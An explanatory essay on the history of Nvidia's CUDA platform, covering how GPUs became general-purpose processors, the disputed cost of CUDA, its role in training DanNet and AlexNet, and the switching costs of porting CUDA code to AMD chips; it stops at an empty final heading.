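# Nvidia's CUDA and how graphics chips became the standard hardware for deep learning

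## What is CUDA, and why did Nvidia build it into every graphics chip?

CUDA is a software platform that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for general calculation. Nvidia is a Californian chip designer that Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded in 1993 to make 3D graphics hardware for PC games. The company announced CUDA in November 2006. The platform consists of a few extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that translates the extended code for the chip, a driver, and libraries of ready-made routines. It is free to download and runs only on Nvidia's hardware. Its first users were scientists and engineers. In 2012 three researchers used it to train AlexNet, an image-recognition system that led much of the AI field to adopt neural networks. Nvidia's chips then became the standard hardware for neural networks.

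### Why drawing pictures led to parallel chips

A computer's main chip, the central processing unit or CPU, has a few complex cores. Each core works through a sequence of instructions quickly, and designers devote much of the silicon to circuits that keep the sequence moving, such as fast local memory and units that guess which instruction will come next. This suits work in which each step depends on the one before. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has many simple cores that do the same calculation on many pieces of data at once. The journalist Stephen Witt, who wrote the Huang biography *The Thinking Machine* (2025), estimated on EconTalk (2026) that about 3 per cent of a classic Intel CPU is active in any clock cycle, compared with 30 or 40 per cent of an Nvidia chip.

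Games pushed graphics chips in this direction. A screen in the early 2000s had about a million pixels, and a game redrew it sixty times a second. The colour of each pixel depends on the light, the surface and the viewing angle at that point, and seldom on the colour of the pixel beside it. Ian Buck, who later led the work on CUDA, told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that the programs for this were only four or perhaps eight instructions long, but ran on every pixel. The same short program therefore ran about sixty million times a second, and the runs could happen in any order. Many simple cores suit this work much better than one core built for long, complicated sequences of instructions.

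### Calculation disguised as graphics

Around 2000 Buck was in a small computer graphics group at Stanford University. The group noticed that these per-pixel programs could also do linear algebra, the matrix arithmetic used in most scientific computing. But a GPU accepted only graphics commands. To multiply two matrices, a researcher had to store the numbers as the colours of an image, tell the chip to draw a triangle, write the multiplication as a rule for colouring that triangle, and read the answer off the finished picture. Nvidia's engineers later wrote in a technical brief, NVIDIA (2006), that the older hardware also lacked integer instructions, handled fractions with loosely defined precision, and could not write a result to memory halfway through a job and read it back in.

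Researchers put up with all this because the chips were fast and cheap. In his Stanford thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware*, Buck (2006) put the peak speed of a GPU costing a few hundred dollars at more than 60 billion arithmetic operations a second, far above that of a consumer CPU.

The Stanford group built Brook so that programmers would no longer have to disguise their calculations as graphics. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes how it adds a few simple constructs to the C programming language for applying one operation to a whole stream of data, while a compiler and runtime system handle the graphics hardware. Nvidia hired Buck the same year. He had learned from talking to possible users in many industries that nobody wanted to learn a new language, even if the old one left speed unused, so his team at Nvidia set out to change C as little as it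 could. But a compiler could not add abilities that the chip lacked, so Nvidia also needed new hardware.

### The GeForce 8800 and the CUDA programming model

The new hardware was the GeForce 8800, a gaming chip that Nvidia had been designing since the summer of 2002. Earlier GPUs had separate units for processing pixels and vertices, the corner points of the triangles that make up a 3D scene. NVIDIA's brief gives the example of a chip with four vertex units and eight pixel units. A scene with complicated shapes keeps the vertex units busy while most of the pixel units stand idle, and a scene with elaborate lighting does the reverse. If all twelve units can do either job, eleven can work on whichever job is heavier at the moment. The top model of the GeForce 8800 replaced the specialised units with 128 identical processors running at 1.35 billion cycles a second.

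A processor that can handle any graphics job is already close to a general-purpose one, so much of what CUDA required was worth building for games alone. For computing, Nvidia added a C compiler, a separate driver, and a block of on-chip memory through which running programs could exchange data.

A CUDA programmer writes most of an application as usual, for the CPU, and marks the computationally heavy part as a kernel, a small program that the GPU runs in thousands of parallel copies called threads. The programmer groups threads into blocks. Threads in the same block can use a small, fast shared memory and wait for one another at set points. All threads can also access the graphics card's large global memory, which is much slower.

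Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, shows how the pieces fit. The product C has a million entries, and the entry in row i and column j is

C[i,j] = A[i,1]×B[1,j] + A[i,2]×B[2,j] + … + A[i,1000]×B[1000,j].

Each entry of the product matrix can be computed independently of the others. A single CPU core computes them one after another in nested loops, taking a billion multiply-and-add steps in all. In CUDA, the programmer replaces the loops over rows and columns with a kernel that computes the sum for one entry, then launches a million threads to run it. Each thread uses its index to determine which i and j to compute. With blocks of 16 × 16 threads, a grid of 63 × 63 blocks covers the whole matrix; the outermost blocks extend past the edge, and the surplus threads do nothing. At one multiply-and-add per processor per cycle, the GeForce 8800's 128 processors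 could in principle finish in about six milliseconds.

In practice, memory access limits the kernel's speed. Each thread needs 2,000 numbers, so the simple kernel makes two billion reads from global memory. In a better kernel, the 256 threads of a block copy one 16 × 16 tile of A and one of B into shared memory. Once both tiles are complete, each thread adds up the sixteen products it can compute from them, and the block moves on to the next pair. Sixteen threads use each number fetched, so traffic to global memory falls to roughly a sixteenth. Threads on earlier GPUs could not share data this way.

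The chip, rather than the programmer, assigns each block to a processor when one becomes free, so the same program runs on a small GPU and runs faster on a large one. Nvidia had long separated programs from the details of the hardware. David Rosenthal, one of its early engineers, recalls in *The Dawn Of Nvidia's Technology* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, that he and Priem designed the company's first chip so that programs dealt only with virtual objects, which let Nvidia change the hardware without breaking those programs. Rosenthal traces CUDA's full name, Compute Unified Device Architecture, to that earlier design, which was called "Unified Device Architecture". Buck told Computer Weekly, for *CUDA at 20* (2026), that code for the first version of CUDA still runs on Nvidia's newest chips.

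Accounts date CUDA to either 2006, when Nvidia announced it, or 2007, when Nvidia released it to the public. The announcement came on 8 November 2006, together with the GeForce 8800, and registered developers received the software then. A public beta followed on 16 February 2007. Version 1.0 came out in June 2007, according to Nvidia's release notes, and extended support from the first 8800 cards to two cheaper models, the GeForce 8600 and 8500. It was still rough. On a Windows PC, a kernel that ran for more than five seconds on the card driving the screen would usually fail.

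### The bet and its cost

The GeForce 8800 cards went on sale at $599 and $449, mainly to devoted gamers, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). Few of these buyers had any use for CUDA, and Nvidia could have kept it for expensive laboratory equipment. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang explains that he put it on gaming cards to attract developers, who he argues choose a platform above all for its installed base, the number of machines already in use that can run its software. His example is x86, Intel's CPU design, which outlasted a string of more elegant rivals even though engineers have always criticised it as inelegant. Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce cards a year, so putting CUDA on all of them could give it an installed base before it had developers, and any student with a gaming PC could start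 writing programs. Gamers would not pay extra for CUDA, but Huang expected to recover the cost later from workstations and supercomputers, where margins were higher.

Nvidia worked for years to get people to use CUDA, according to a reader's extracts on the annotation service Hypothesis (2025), which appear to come from Tae Kim's company history *The Nvidia Way* (2024). Mark Berger, who handled the life sciences for Nvidia, gave researchers GPUs and basic mathematical libraries, since scientists would rather design experiments than write such libraries themselves. Nvidia's David Kirk taught the first course of its kind on the subject and wrote the textbook with his colleague Hwu. The extracts also describe a dispute with a scientist named Walker, who had done much to spread CUDA. After joining the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, he built a computing cluster from thousands of gaming cards at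 about $800 each. An Nvidia vice-president told him he should be buying the enterprise products, and he refused. The gaming cards had helped spread CUDA, but they were competing with the more expensive products that Huang counted on to pay for it.

By early 2009, CUDA had more than 25,000 developers and over 100 universities were teaching it, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2009), its annual report to the US securities regulator. A joint review of Kim's and Witt's books in the Claremont Review of Books puts CUDA downloads at a few hundred a year. Witt's own figure on EconTalk, about 100,000 a year by 2008 or 2009, is far more consistent with the filing.

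The cost of CUDA is harder to establish, because most of the figures are recollections. Huang says that CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50 per cent when its gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) was 35 per cent. He says that this consumed the entire gross profit, and that the company's market value fell from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion. Buck told Computer Weekly that CUDA cost billions and made no money for ten years. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), cites a company estimate from 2017 of at least $10 billion, and notes that Huang gave the software away but made sure that it worked only with Nvidia's chips. Witt also gives $10 billion, perhaps from the same estimate, and puts research spending at more than $1 billion a year. Nvidia's annual sales in these years were between $3 billion and $4 billion. Sums this large almost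 certainly include the design of chips that Nvidia would have needed for games anyway.

Witt warns that the details of Huang's anecdotes "tend to shift around a bit over time", and the accounts do differ. The table shows sales and profits from NVIDIA's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010) alongside year-end market values from Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January.

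| Fiscal year ending | Sales | Net profit or loss | Market value the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | $3.07 billion | $449 million | $13.2 billion |
| January 2008 | $4.10 billion | $798 million | $18.9 billion |
| January 2009 | $3.42 billion | −$30 million | $4.3 billion |
| January 2010 | $3.33 billion | −$68 million | $10.4 billion |

In the first full year after the launch, with CUDA already on its new chips, Nvidia's profit rose by more than three quarters and its market value by 44 per cent. Its gross margin in early 2008 was 44.6 per cent, according to HotHardware's *Nvidia Takes A Pounding On Wall Street*. A 50 per cent rise in costs may describe particular chips, but it cannot describe the whole company. The market value also never fell to Huang's figure of $1.5 billion in this period. The shares reached their low of $5.75 in the quarter to January 2009, which valued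 the company at roughly $3.1 billion, based on about 545 million shares outstanding. The closest year-end value to Huang's figure is $1.8 billion, from 2002, four years before CUDA.

Nvidia's share price did collapse in 2008, but mostly for reasons other than CUDA. On 2 July NVIDIA (2008) cut its sales forecast, blaming weak markets, a delayed product and price cuts to meet competition, and announced a charge of $150 million to $200 million for laptop chips with weak packaging material. The shares fell 31 per cent the next day. *Miss by chipmaker Nvidia rattles investors* (Moritz, 2008) reports that analysts blamed unsold stock, rivals gaining ground and a shift by computer makers to cheaper built-in graphics. CUDA was not among their explanations. The financial crisis followed, and over the year to January 2009 Nvidia's shareholders lost 69 per cent, while the S&P index of semiconductor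 companies lost 40 per cent. Roughly half of the value that would have remained after the general slump was therefore lost for reasons particular to Nvidia.

The losses of the next two years look similar. Without the charges for faulty chips, and a one-off charge in fiscal 2010 for buying back employees' stock options, Nvidia would have made an operating profit of roughly $120 million in the first year and $140 million in the second. Both figures are far below the $836 million of fiscal 2008, and CUDA may account for part of the gap, since a company whose chips cost more to make has less room to match a rival's price cuts. It is impossible to tell how much, because Nvidia reported its results by product line and CUDA was not one. Nvidia still held a comfortable $1.26 billion in cash and securities at the lowest point, in January 2009, which casts doubt on Huang's description of the decision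 as close to an existential threat.

The recollections are accurate about the length of the wait. Nvidia was worth $7.7 billion at the end of 2012, less than when it launched CUDA, and did not finish a year above its 2007 value until 2016. Witt says that by then activist investors had bought shares and pressed for changes to the board.

### Luck or foresight

Nothing in the launch documents suggests that Nvidia built CUDA for AI. In its November 2006 announcement, NVIDIA (2006) listed product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses, and quoted customers who simulated the radio behaviour of mobile phones and analysed seismic surveys for oil companies. For the public beta, NVIDIA (2007) added bioscience and financial modelling. The technical brief on the GeForce 8800 does mention AI, but as a job for the CPU, which would be free to run a game's AI while the GPU computed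 smoke and explosions. According to Witt, Nvidia drew up a huge list of possible applications, with computer vision, the field in which AlexNet appeared, at the bottom. Miller thinks Huang could see the potential of AI only dimly at the time.

One can call CUDA's success luck, because its makers had barely considered the use that made it valuable, and plenty of companies had failed at parallel computing before. Other companies also had the same basic idea. ATI, Nvidia's main rival in graphics, was offering similar processors in 2006, and Intel had its own parallel chip project in those years.

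Witt mostly rejects this reading. He argues that Nvidia was trying to open up some new branch of science without knowing which, and that it intended from the start to tie whoever succeeded to its hardware. He connects the plan to Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a business book about established firms that lose to newcomers because they ignore small, unprofitable groups of customers. Huang assigned the book to his executives and hired Christensen as a consultant. Witt says Intel's managers also saw the opportunity, but their investors would not accept lower margins. As far as the extracts show, Kim's explanation is more practical and rests on free cards, ready-made libraries, a textbook and users like Walker. Both accounts are consistent with what Nvidia built, which was a general tool in a familiar language, on every card, with no particular application in mind.

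Almost any success would count as winning a bet on "some" breakthrough. Motorola, Chevron and GE's health-care business were using Nvidia's computing products by early 2009, so Witt overstated the case when he told Lichtenberg (2025), in an interview for *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, that CUDA was built "without any users, without any customers". In 2012 Oak Ridge National Laboratory built Titan, then the most powerful supercomputer in the world, with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. CUDA did well in the scientific market that Huang had aimed at, but if Buck is right about the ten years without profit, that market had not repaid the investment by the time AI did.

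## How did graphics chips come to train neural networks, and what did they contribute to AlexNet?

Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which was also central to the scientific programs that CUDA's first users wrote. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. To train the network, a program makes predictions for a batch of examples, uses backpropagation to calculate how the error depends on each weight, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for thousands of batches.

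### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

Take a layer with n inputs and m units. Its weights form a matrix W with m rows and n columns. The inputs for a batch of b examples form a matrix X with n rows and b columns, and one product gives the totals for every unit and every example:

Y = WX

Backpropagation then supplies a matrix D, the same size as Y, which gives how the error changes with each entry of Y. Multiplying D by Xᵀ (X with its rows and columns swapped) gives how the error changes with each weight, and multiplying Wᵀ by D gives how it changes with each input from the layer below. These two products and the original WX each take m × n × b multiply-and-add steps, so training on an example takes about three times as much computation as making a prediction for it.

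One layer of AlexNet has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, and the network was trained on batches of 128 images. Each matrix product for that layer takes 2.1 billion multiply-add steps but involves only 16.8 million weights, so the chip can reuse each weight across all 128 images and read its slow global memory less often.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. A program can do this as a matrix multiplication by copying each patch of the picture into a column of one matrix and each filter into a row of another, then multiplying the two. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard introduced this rearrangement at Microsoft Research in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). Warden reproduces measurements of a network like AlexNet recognising images in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (2015). The layers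 that rely on matrix multiplication took 95 per cent of the running time on a GPU and 89 per cent on a CPU.

### Neural networks on gaming cards

Researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips before CUDA existed. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, lists a GPU network by Oh and Jung from 2004. In 2005, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, described a two-layer network trained on ATI and Nvidia cards to read handwritten digits. One of the three, Ian Buck, went on to lead CUDA. Their implementation needed about twenty small pixel programs. Because pixels could not exchange numbers, even adding up a row of products took several passes.

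The gains were modest. Nvidia's card trained their largest network 3.3 times as fast as a basic CPU program, but Intel's math library also made the CPU 2.2 times as fast. ATI's card was 7 times as fast, but it rounded numbers too coarsely to register small changes in the weights, and the trained network made about twice as many errors. Chellapilla and his colleagues also saw a modest gain. Their GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original program, but rearranging the calculation and using a good CPU library already made it 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, so the graphics card itself added perhaps a third.

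CUDA and newer cards made larger networks practical. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng wanted to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data, with 100 million weights. Published deep belief networks at the time had between 1 and 4 million. A common way to use many CPU cores is to give each core a share of the examples and combine the results, but in these networks each update to the weights depends on the one before. They therefore divided the work within each update among the GPU's thousands of threads.

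Data moves slowly between a computer's main memory and its graphics card, so a program that sends the weights back and forth for every batch can lose most of the GPU's advantage. Raina and colleagues kept all the weights in the card's own memory during training and copied them back only at the end. Their program occasionally copied a large block of examples onto the card, then drew small batches from it to update the weights. Steinkraus and colleagues had done much the same in 2005. The drawback is that the network has to fit in the card's memory, and the GeForce GTX 280 that Raina and colleagues used had 1 GB.

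They compared this card with a dual-core CPU by timing how long each took to process a million examples for a single layer.

| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

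Raina and colleagues attribute the higher speed-ups to the GPU's efficiency on large matrices, but their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown matters more. Between the second row and the last, the number of weights grows about elevenfold and the GPU's time ninefold, while the CPU's time grows 42-fold. If the CPU's time had grown only as fast as the number of weights, the last speed-up would be about 19-fold.

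### The dispute over the speed-ups

By 2010 researchers in many fields were reporting that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), all Intel employees, tested such claims on fourteen typical parallel workloads in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. With code tuned for each chip, they found that the Nvidia GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times as fast as a quad-core Intel Core i7. It was 3.9 times as fast on matrix multiplication, but slower on sorting and one physics calculation. They attributed the larger published ratios partly to comparisons of carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code, or of a powerful graphics card with a laptop processor.

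Nvidia publicised the paper, in which Intel's own engineers had found an older Nvidia card to be faster than one of Intel's best desktop chips. According to Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing*, an Intel spokesman complained that Nvidia had taken a small part of the paper out of context. Intel had an obvious interest in making the GPU look slower, but the measurements did not especially disadvantage the GPU, since they left out the time needed to move data onto the card.

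Raina and colleagues used one of the fastest CPU libraries available, so the complaint about untuned code does not apply to them. But their CPU had only two cores, and Intel's newer chip had roughly twice its peak speed. Halving the speed-ups in the first two rows of the table gives 6 to 8 times. With good code on both sides, training on a GPU of that period seems to have been about 4 to 8 times as fast as on a CPU.

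### DanNet

A factor of that size still matters a lot when training takes weeks. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, tested whether large, plain networks failed, as many researchers believed, or just needed more training. They used ordinary backpropagation, by then decades old, and created extra examples by slightly distorting the images. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35 per cent of the test digits, against 0.39 per cent for the best earlier and more complicated method. It trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. They measured a 40-fold speed-up over their CPU on the main routines, which implies that the same training would have taken about six months on the CPU. Even if better CPU code had closed most of that gap, one experiment would have taken weeks.

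The group then moved to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) report speed-ups of 10 to 60 times over a CPU program. Only a compiler had optimised that program, so Intel's objection has some merit here. They describe tuning CUDA code by hand as "very time-consuming and error prone", and avoided much of it by relying on a memory cache that Nvidia had built into its latest cards. Replacing a GTX 285 with a GTX 480 made their program two to three times as fast.

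A network from this line of work, later called DanNet after Dan Cireşan, won four image-recognition contests before AlexNet appeared. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, places all four in 2011. Schmidhuber, who ran the laboratory, gives more precise dates in SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021): Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in May 2012 and object detection in large images in September 2012. In the traffic-sign contest, a year before AlexNet, DanNet, a convolutional network running on Nvidia gaming cards, beat rival programs and made about half as many errors as human test subjects. Hsu notes, however, that the datasets were small and most of the computer vision field carried on as before.

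### AlexNet

ImageNet was much larger. Fei-Fei Li began the project in 2006 to collect pictures for every English noun, and paid online workers to label them. From 2010 her team ran a yearly contest in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. At the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever believed neural networks would keep improving with more data, and persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to enter the contest, with Geoffrey Hinton supervising. Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a CUDA program for training convolutional networks on small images. He extended it to use more than one GPU and ran it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

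In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe AlexNet, which has 60 million weights in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each.

They used two cards because the network they wanted was too big for one. Each card held half of the filters in each convolutional layer. To limit traffic, the cards exchanged results only at certain points. Filters in the third layer read the output of the second layer from both cards, for instance, while those in the fourth read only from their own card. Compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in each convolutional layer, the larger network lowered the top-1 error by 1.7 percentage points and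 the top-5 error by 1.2. (Top-1 error is the share of images for which the program's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error the share for which all of its first five guesses are wrong.)

AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of ImageNet pictures. A single network of the basic design had an error of 18.2 per cent on the validation images, so it would very probably have won by itself. It would probably also have won on one card, since the second card had lowered the error by only 1.2 points and the winning margin was nearly 11.

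The amount of calculation is easy to estimate. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.72 billion multiply-and-add steps, or twice as many single operations. Training triples this, and 90 passes through 1.2 million images make 108 million presentations:

0.72 billion × 2 × 3 × 108 million ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

Over five and a half days, that is about 10¹² operations a second. A GTX 580 has 512 cores running at 1.54 billion cycles a second, and each core can do one multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, per cycle. Two cards therefore have a combined peak of 3.2 × 10¹² operations a second, and Krizhevsky's program averaged nearly a third of that. This is a good result for one student's code, given that *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports only 1.2 × 10¹² operations a second for plain matrix multiplication on an overclocked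 GTX 580.

By the same calculation, training AlexNet would have taken 58 days on a Core i7, which Intel's engineers measured at 94 billion operations a second on matrix multiplication. If the CPU lost the same share of its time to other work as the GPUs did, training would have taken nearly five months. Intel's 2011 chips could roughly halve these times. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. At five and a half days per run, a year allowed more than sixty runs, compared with two to five on a CPU that needed two and a half to five months for each. Researchers in 2012 could not have worked out the best settings without training the network, so the number of attempts probably mattered as much as the speed of each one.

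About 26 of those Core i7 chips would match the two cards in raw speed. A university has more PCs than that, but the network between them would have slowed training. Coates and colleagues calculate that copying 250 million weights between machines takes at least 8 seconds over an ordinary office network. At that rate, copying AlexNet's 60 million weights would take about 2 seconds, while the two GTX 580s finished a whole batch of 128 images in just over half a second. With the methods that most laboratories had, the PCs would have spent most of their time waiting for one another.

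### Whether deep learning needed CUDA

AlexNet depended on more than speed. DanNet had fast GPU code a year earlier but lacked a dataset on which a win would impress the whole field. AlexNet also had better methods. Its units used the rectified linear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test on small images, a network of these units reached a set level of training error six times as fast as one with the older S-shaped function that Cireşan and colleagues had used. That gain is as large as a GPU's advantage over a well-programmed CPU in 2009, and it required no extra hardware. Another method, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that the network cannot simply memorise its examples. Without it, AlexNet overfitted badly. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, and the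 GPUs' speed helped make that practical.

Google showed in the same year that very large networks could be trained without GPUs. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores for three days. Even without labels, some of the network's units came to respond to human faces or cats. After further training on labelled images, the network correctly classified 15.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures among 20,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70 per cent on the previous best.

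Few others had access to 1,000 machines, but cheap computing made the experiment possible for a university group. In 2013, Coates and colleagues repeated the face-detection result on three machines with four gaming cards each. The team included an Nvidia researcher and Andrew Ng, who had also worked on the Google experiment. Training took a couple of days, though the team still needed special high-speed links between the machines and a lot of expert programming. They then used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion weights, about six times as many as the smaller network had. The larger network's best face-detecting unit was slightly worse, with 86.5 per cent accuracy compared with 88.2 per cent for the smaller network's.

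CPUs could evidently do the work, then, but at a price that only a company like Google would pay. GPUs removed that obstacle, but neural networks may not have won on merit alone. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Some of the early GPU work fits this description closely, because the chip influenced what the researchers built. Steinkraus and his colleagues considered several kinds of machine learning for their graphics cards and chose neural networks. They rejected the others, including decision trees and support vector machines, a leading rival of neural networks at the time, because they needed too much memory access. Coates and colleagues found that their first program used less than a third of the GPU's speed, so they regrouped the network's units to turn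 the calculation into ordinary matrix products.

Luck had earlier favoured simple methods, which ordinary CPUs helped in the same way that GPUs later helped large networks. Raina and colleagues point out that simple statistical models often beat sophisticated ones in language processing because researchers could train them on far more data. The lottery argument is therefore a strong explanation of timing. It is much harder to show that a better idea lost, because nobody tried the alternatives with comparable computing power, and AlexNet did beat methods that computer vision researchers had developed for years. Hooker is more concerned that increasingly specialised chips make it expensive to try anything unusual. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware designed around transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

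CUDA is only part of this history, since a GPU can run without it. The experiments of 2004 to 2006 used graphics commands, and ATI's cards did well in them except in rounding. Large neural networks would very probably have arrived without CUDA, because ATI's similar processors and the demand from gamers would still have existed, and other researchers were already looking for ways to use such processors.

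Without CUDA, large neural networks trained on graphics chips would probably have arrived later, though it is hard to say by how much. Cireşan and colleagues describe the pre-CUDA programs as hard to write and debug, and those programs handled small networks with small gains. With CUDA, Krizhevsky could write and rewrite the code for a very large network almost alone. Raina's group, Cireşan's, Krizhevsky's and Coates's all used CUDA on GeForce cards made for games, as Huang had hoped researchers would. CUDA's clearest effect was on which company's chips researchers used, because after AlexNet won, other laboratories wanted to copy cuda-convnet, which ran only on Nvidia's.

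## Why is software written for CUDA hard to move to other chips?

Running Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet on another company's chip meant spending time and money and losing performance. These are called switching costs, and platform lock-in occurs when they keep users on a platform even though a rival product is as good or cheaper. In 2012 one skilled programmer could still have rewritten the few kernels that mattered. Switching became harder as Nvidia and others built more software on top of them.

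### From kernels to frameworks

Nvidia's compiler turns a CUDA kernel into instructions that only Nvidia's GPUs can run. The language is a fairly small obstacle, because a rival can write a compiler for a very similar one. Keeping a kernel fast on another chip is harder, because its speed depends on how many threads the chip runs together, how much shared memory each block has and how long a read from global memory takes.

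By 2014 several groups had written frameworks, software that lets researchers define and train neural networks without writing kernels. Caffe, Theano and Torch7 each had their own hand-tuned kernels, which their developers had to retune whenever Nvidia changed its chips. In September 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made neural-network operations, so that framework developers would not have to tune their own.

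Computing a convolution as a matrix multiplication can fill a graphics card's memory, because the rearranged matrix can repeat each pixel up to 121 times for an 11 × 11 filter. Nvidia's cuDNN library assembles this matrix one tile at a time in on-chip memory, never storing it whole, and fetches the next tile while it multiplies the current one (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014).

Caffe users could turn on cuDNN with a single setting, and it made training a standard network 1.36 times as fast. cuDNN ran at between 0.8 and 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, the successor to Krizhevsky's own program, so the best hand-written code was sometimes still faster. Framework developers probably cared more about not having to retune their code for each new chip. On Nvidia's next generation of chips, cuDNN used a larger share of the hardware's peak speed, and nobody outside Nvidia had to change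 anything.

Most researchers used cuDNN through frameworks instead of calling it directly, as InfoQ's *Nvidia Introduces cuDNN, a CUDA-based library for Deep Neural Networks* (2014) predicted. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2016, and Nvidia kept tuning its libraries for both. In *How did CUDA succeed?* (2025), Lattner argues that Google and Meta were happy to leave this work to Nvidia because their best engineers had more profitable work to do. Lattner's company sells a rival to CUDA, but his explanation is plausible because Nvidia was offering to do expensive work for free.

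New methods still tend to reach Nvidia's chips first. According to Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300*, a new method often comes with a kernel tuned only for the latest Nvidia hardware. Lattner gives the example of FlashAttention-3, a fast version of a central operation in language models. Its developers wrote it only for Nvidia's Hopper chips.

The CUDA toolkit also includes programs for finding errors and slow spots in kernels. Large models need another library, NCCL, which lets many Nvidia GPUs exchange results. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has a counterpart called RCCL. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes work by engineers at Meta and AMD to improve RCCL, which was only half as fast as NCCL when they began. RCCL was slow partly because it sent data in 128-byte pieces, which suited Nvidia's chips but straddled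 the 64-byte units of AMD's cache. After a redesign, its speed came within 10 to 15 per cent of NCCL's.

Finally, making a model run fast takes skilled engineers, who have mostly learned their skills on Nvidia's chips. Buck told Computer Weekly that 400 Nvidia engineers spent four months making DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, run four times as fast on the same hardware. That is about 130 years of work for one person, although Buck says 95 per cent of the improvements apply to other models too.

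### Moving one model to an AMD chip

Meta, for example, wants to train a recommendation model on AMD's MI350X instead of Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation. The model, which predicts what a user will click on, is written in PyTorch with one custom CUDA kernel. Before the model looks up users and items in its tables, this kernel checks that every index is valid and counts the bad ones.

The Python code that defines the network carries over to AMD chips almost unchanged. To compute a matrix product, PyTorch calls a library in AMD's ROCm platform instead of one in Nvidia's CUDA platform.

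The custom kernel has to be translated. ROCm includes HIP, a programming interface that follows CUDA so closely that a tool can do most of the translation by replacing names. For example, cudaMalloc, the CUDA command that reserves memory on the card, becomes hipMalloc. The kernel then compiles and gives the right answers.

A CUDA kernel may still be slow after it is moved to another chip. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's MI350X in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes 32 can leave part of each group idle. In a kernel that counts bad indices, the bigger problem is that every thread that finds any adds its count to the same number in global memory, and the hardware has to make these additions one at a time. The MI350X has eight compute chiplets with separate caches, which must coordinate over slower links. As the share of bad indices rose from zero to 20 per cent, the kernel's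 running time grew 3.3-fold on Nvidia's B200 and 8.5-fold on the MI350X.

Meta's engineers solved this by changing the algorithm, which a tool that replaces names could not have done. The 1,024 threads of a block now add up their counts in shared memory, in ten rounds of pairwise addition, and one thread adds the total to the global counter. This reduces about a million global additions to about a thousand. With 20 per cent bad indices, the new kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as the old one on the MI350X and overtook the B200.

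Across ten models that Meta uses in production, AMD's MI350X trained at between 82 and 130 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's B200, with an average of 101 per cent. Tuning and changes to the models had made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port. Matrix multiplication still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on AMD's chip, partly because AMD's library is less mature and partly because the chip has no circuits for a number format that Nvidia's supports. The comparison favours AMD in one respect, because Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000 so that air could cool it, but gave the MI350X the full 1,000.

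### The feedback loop

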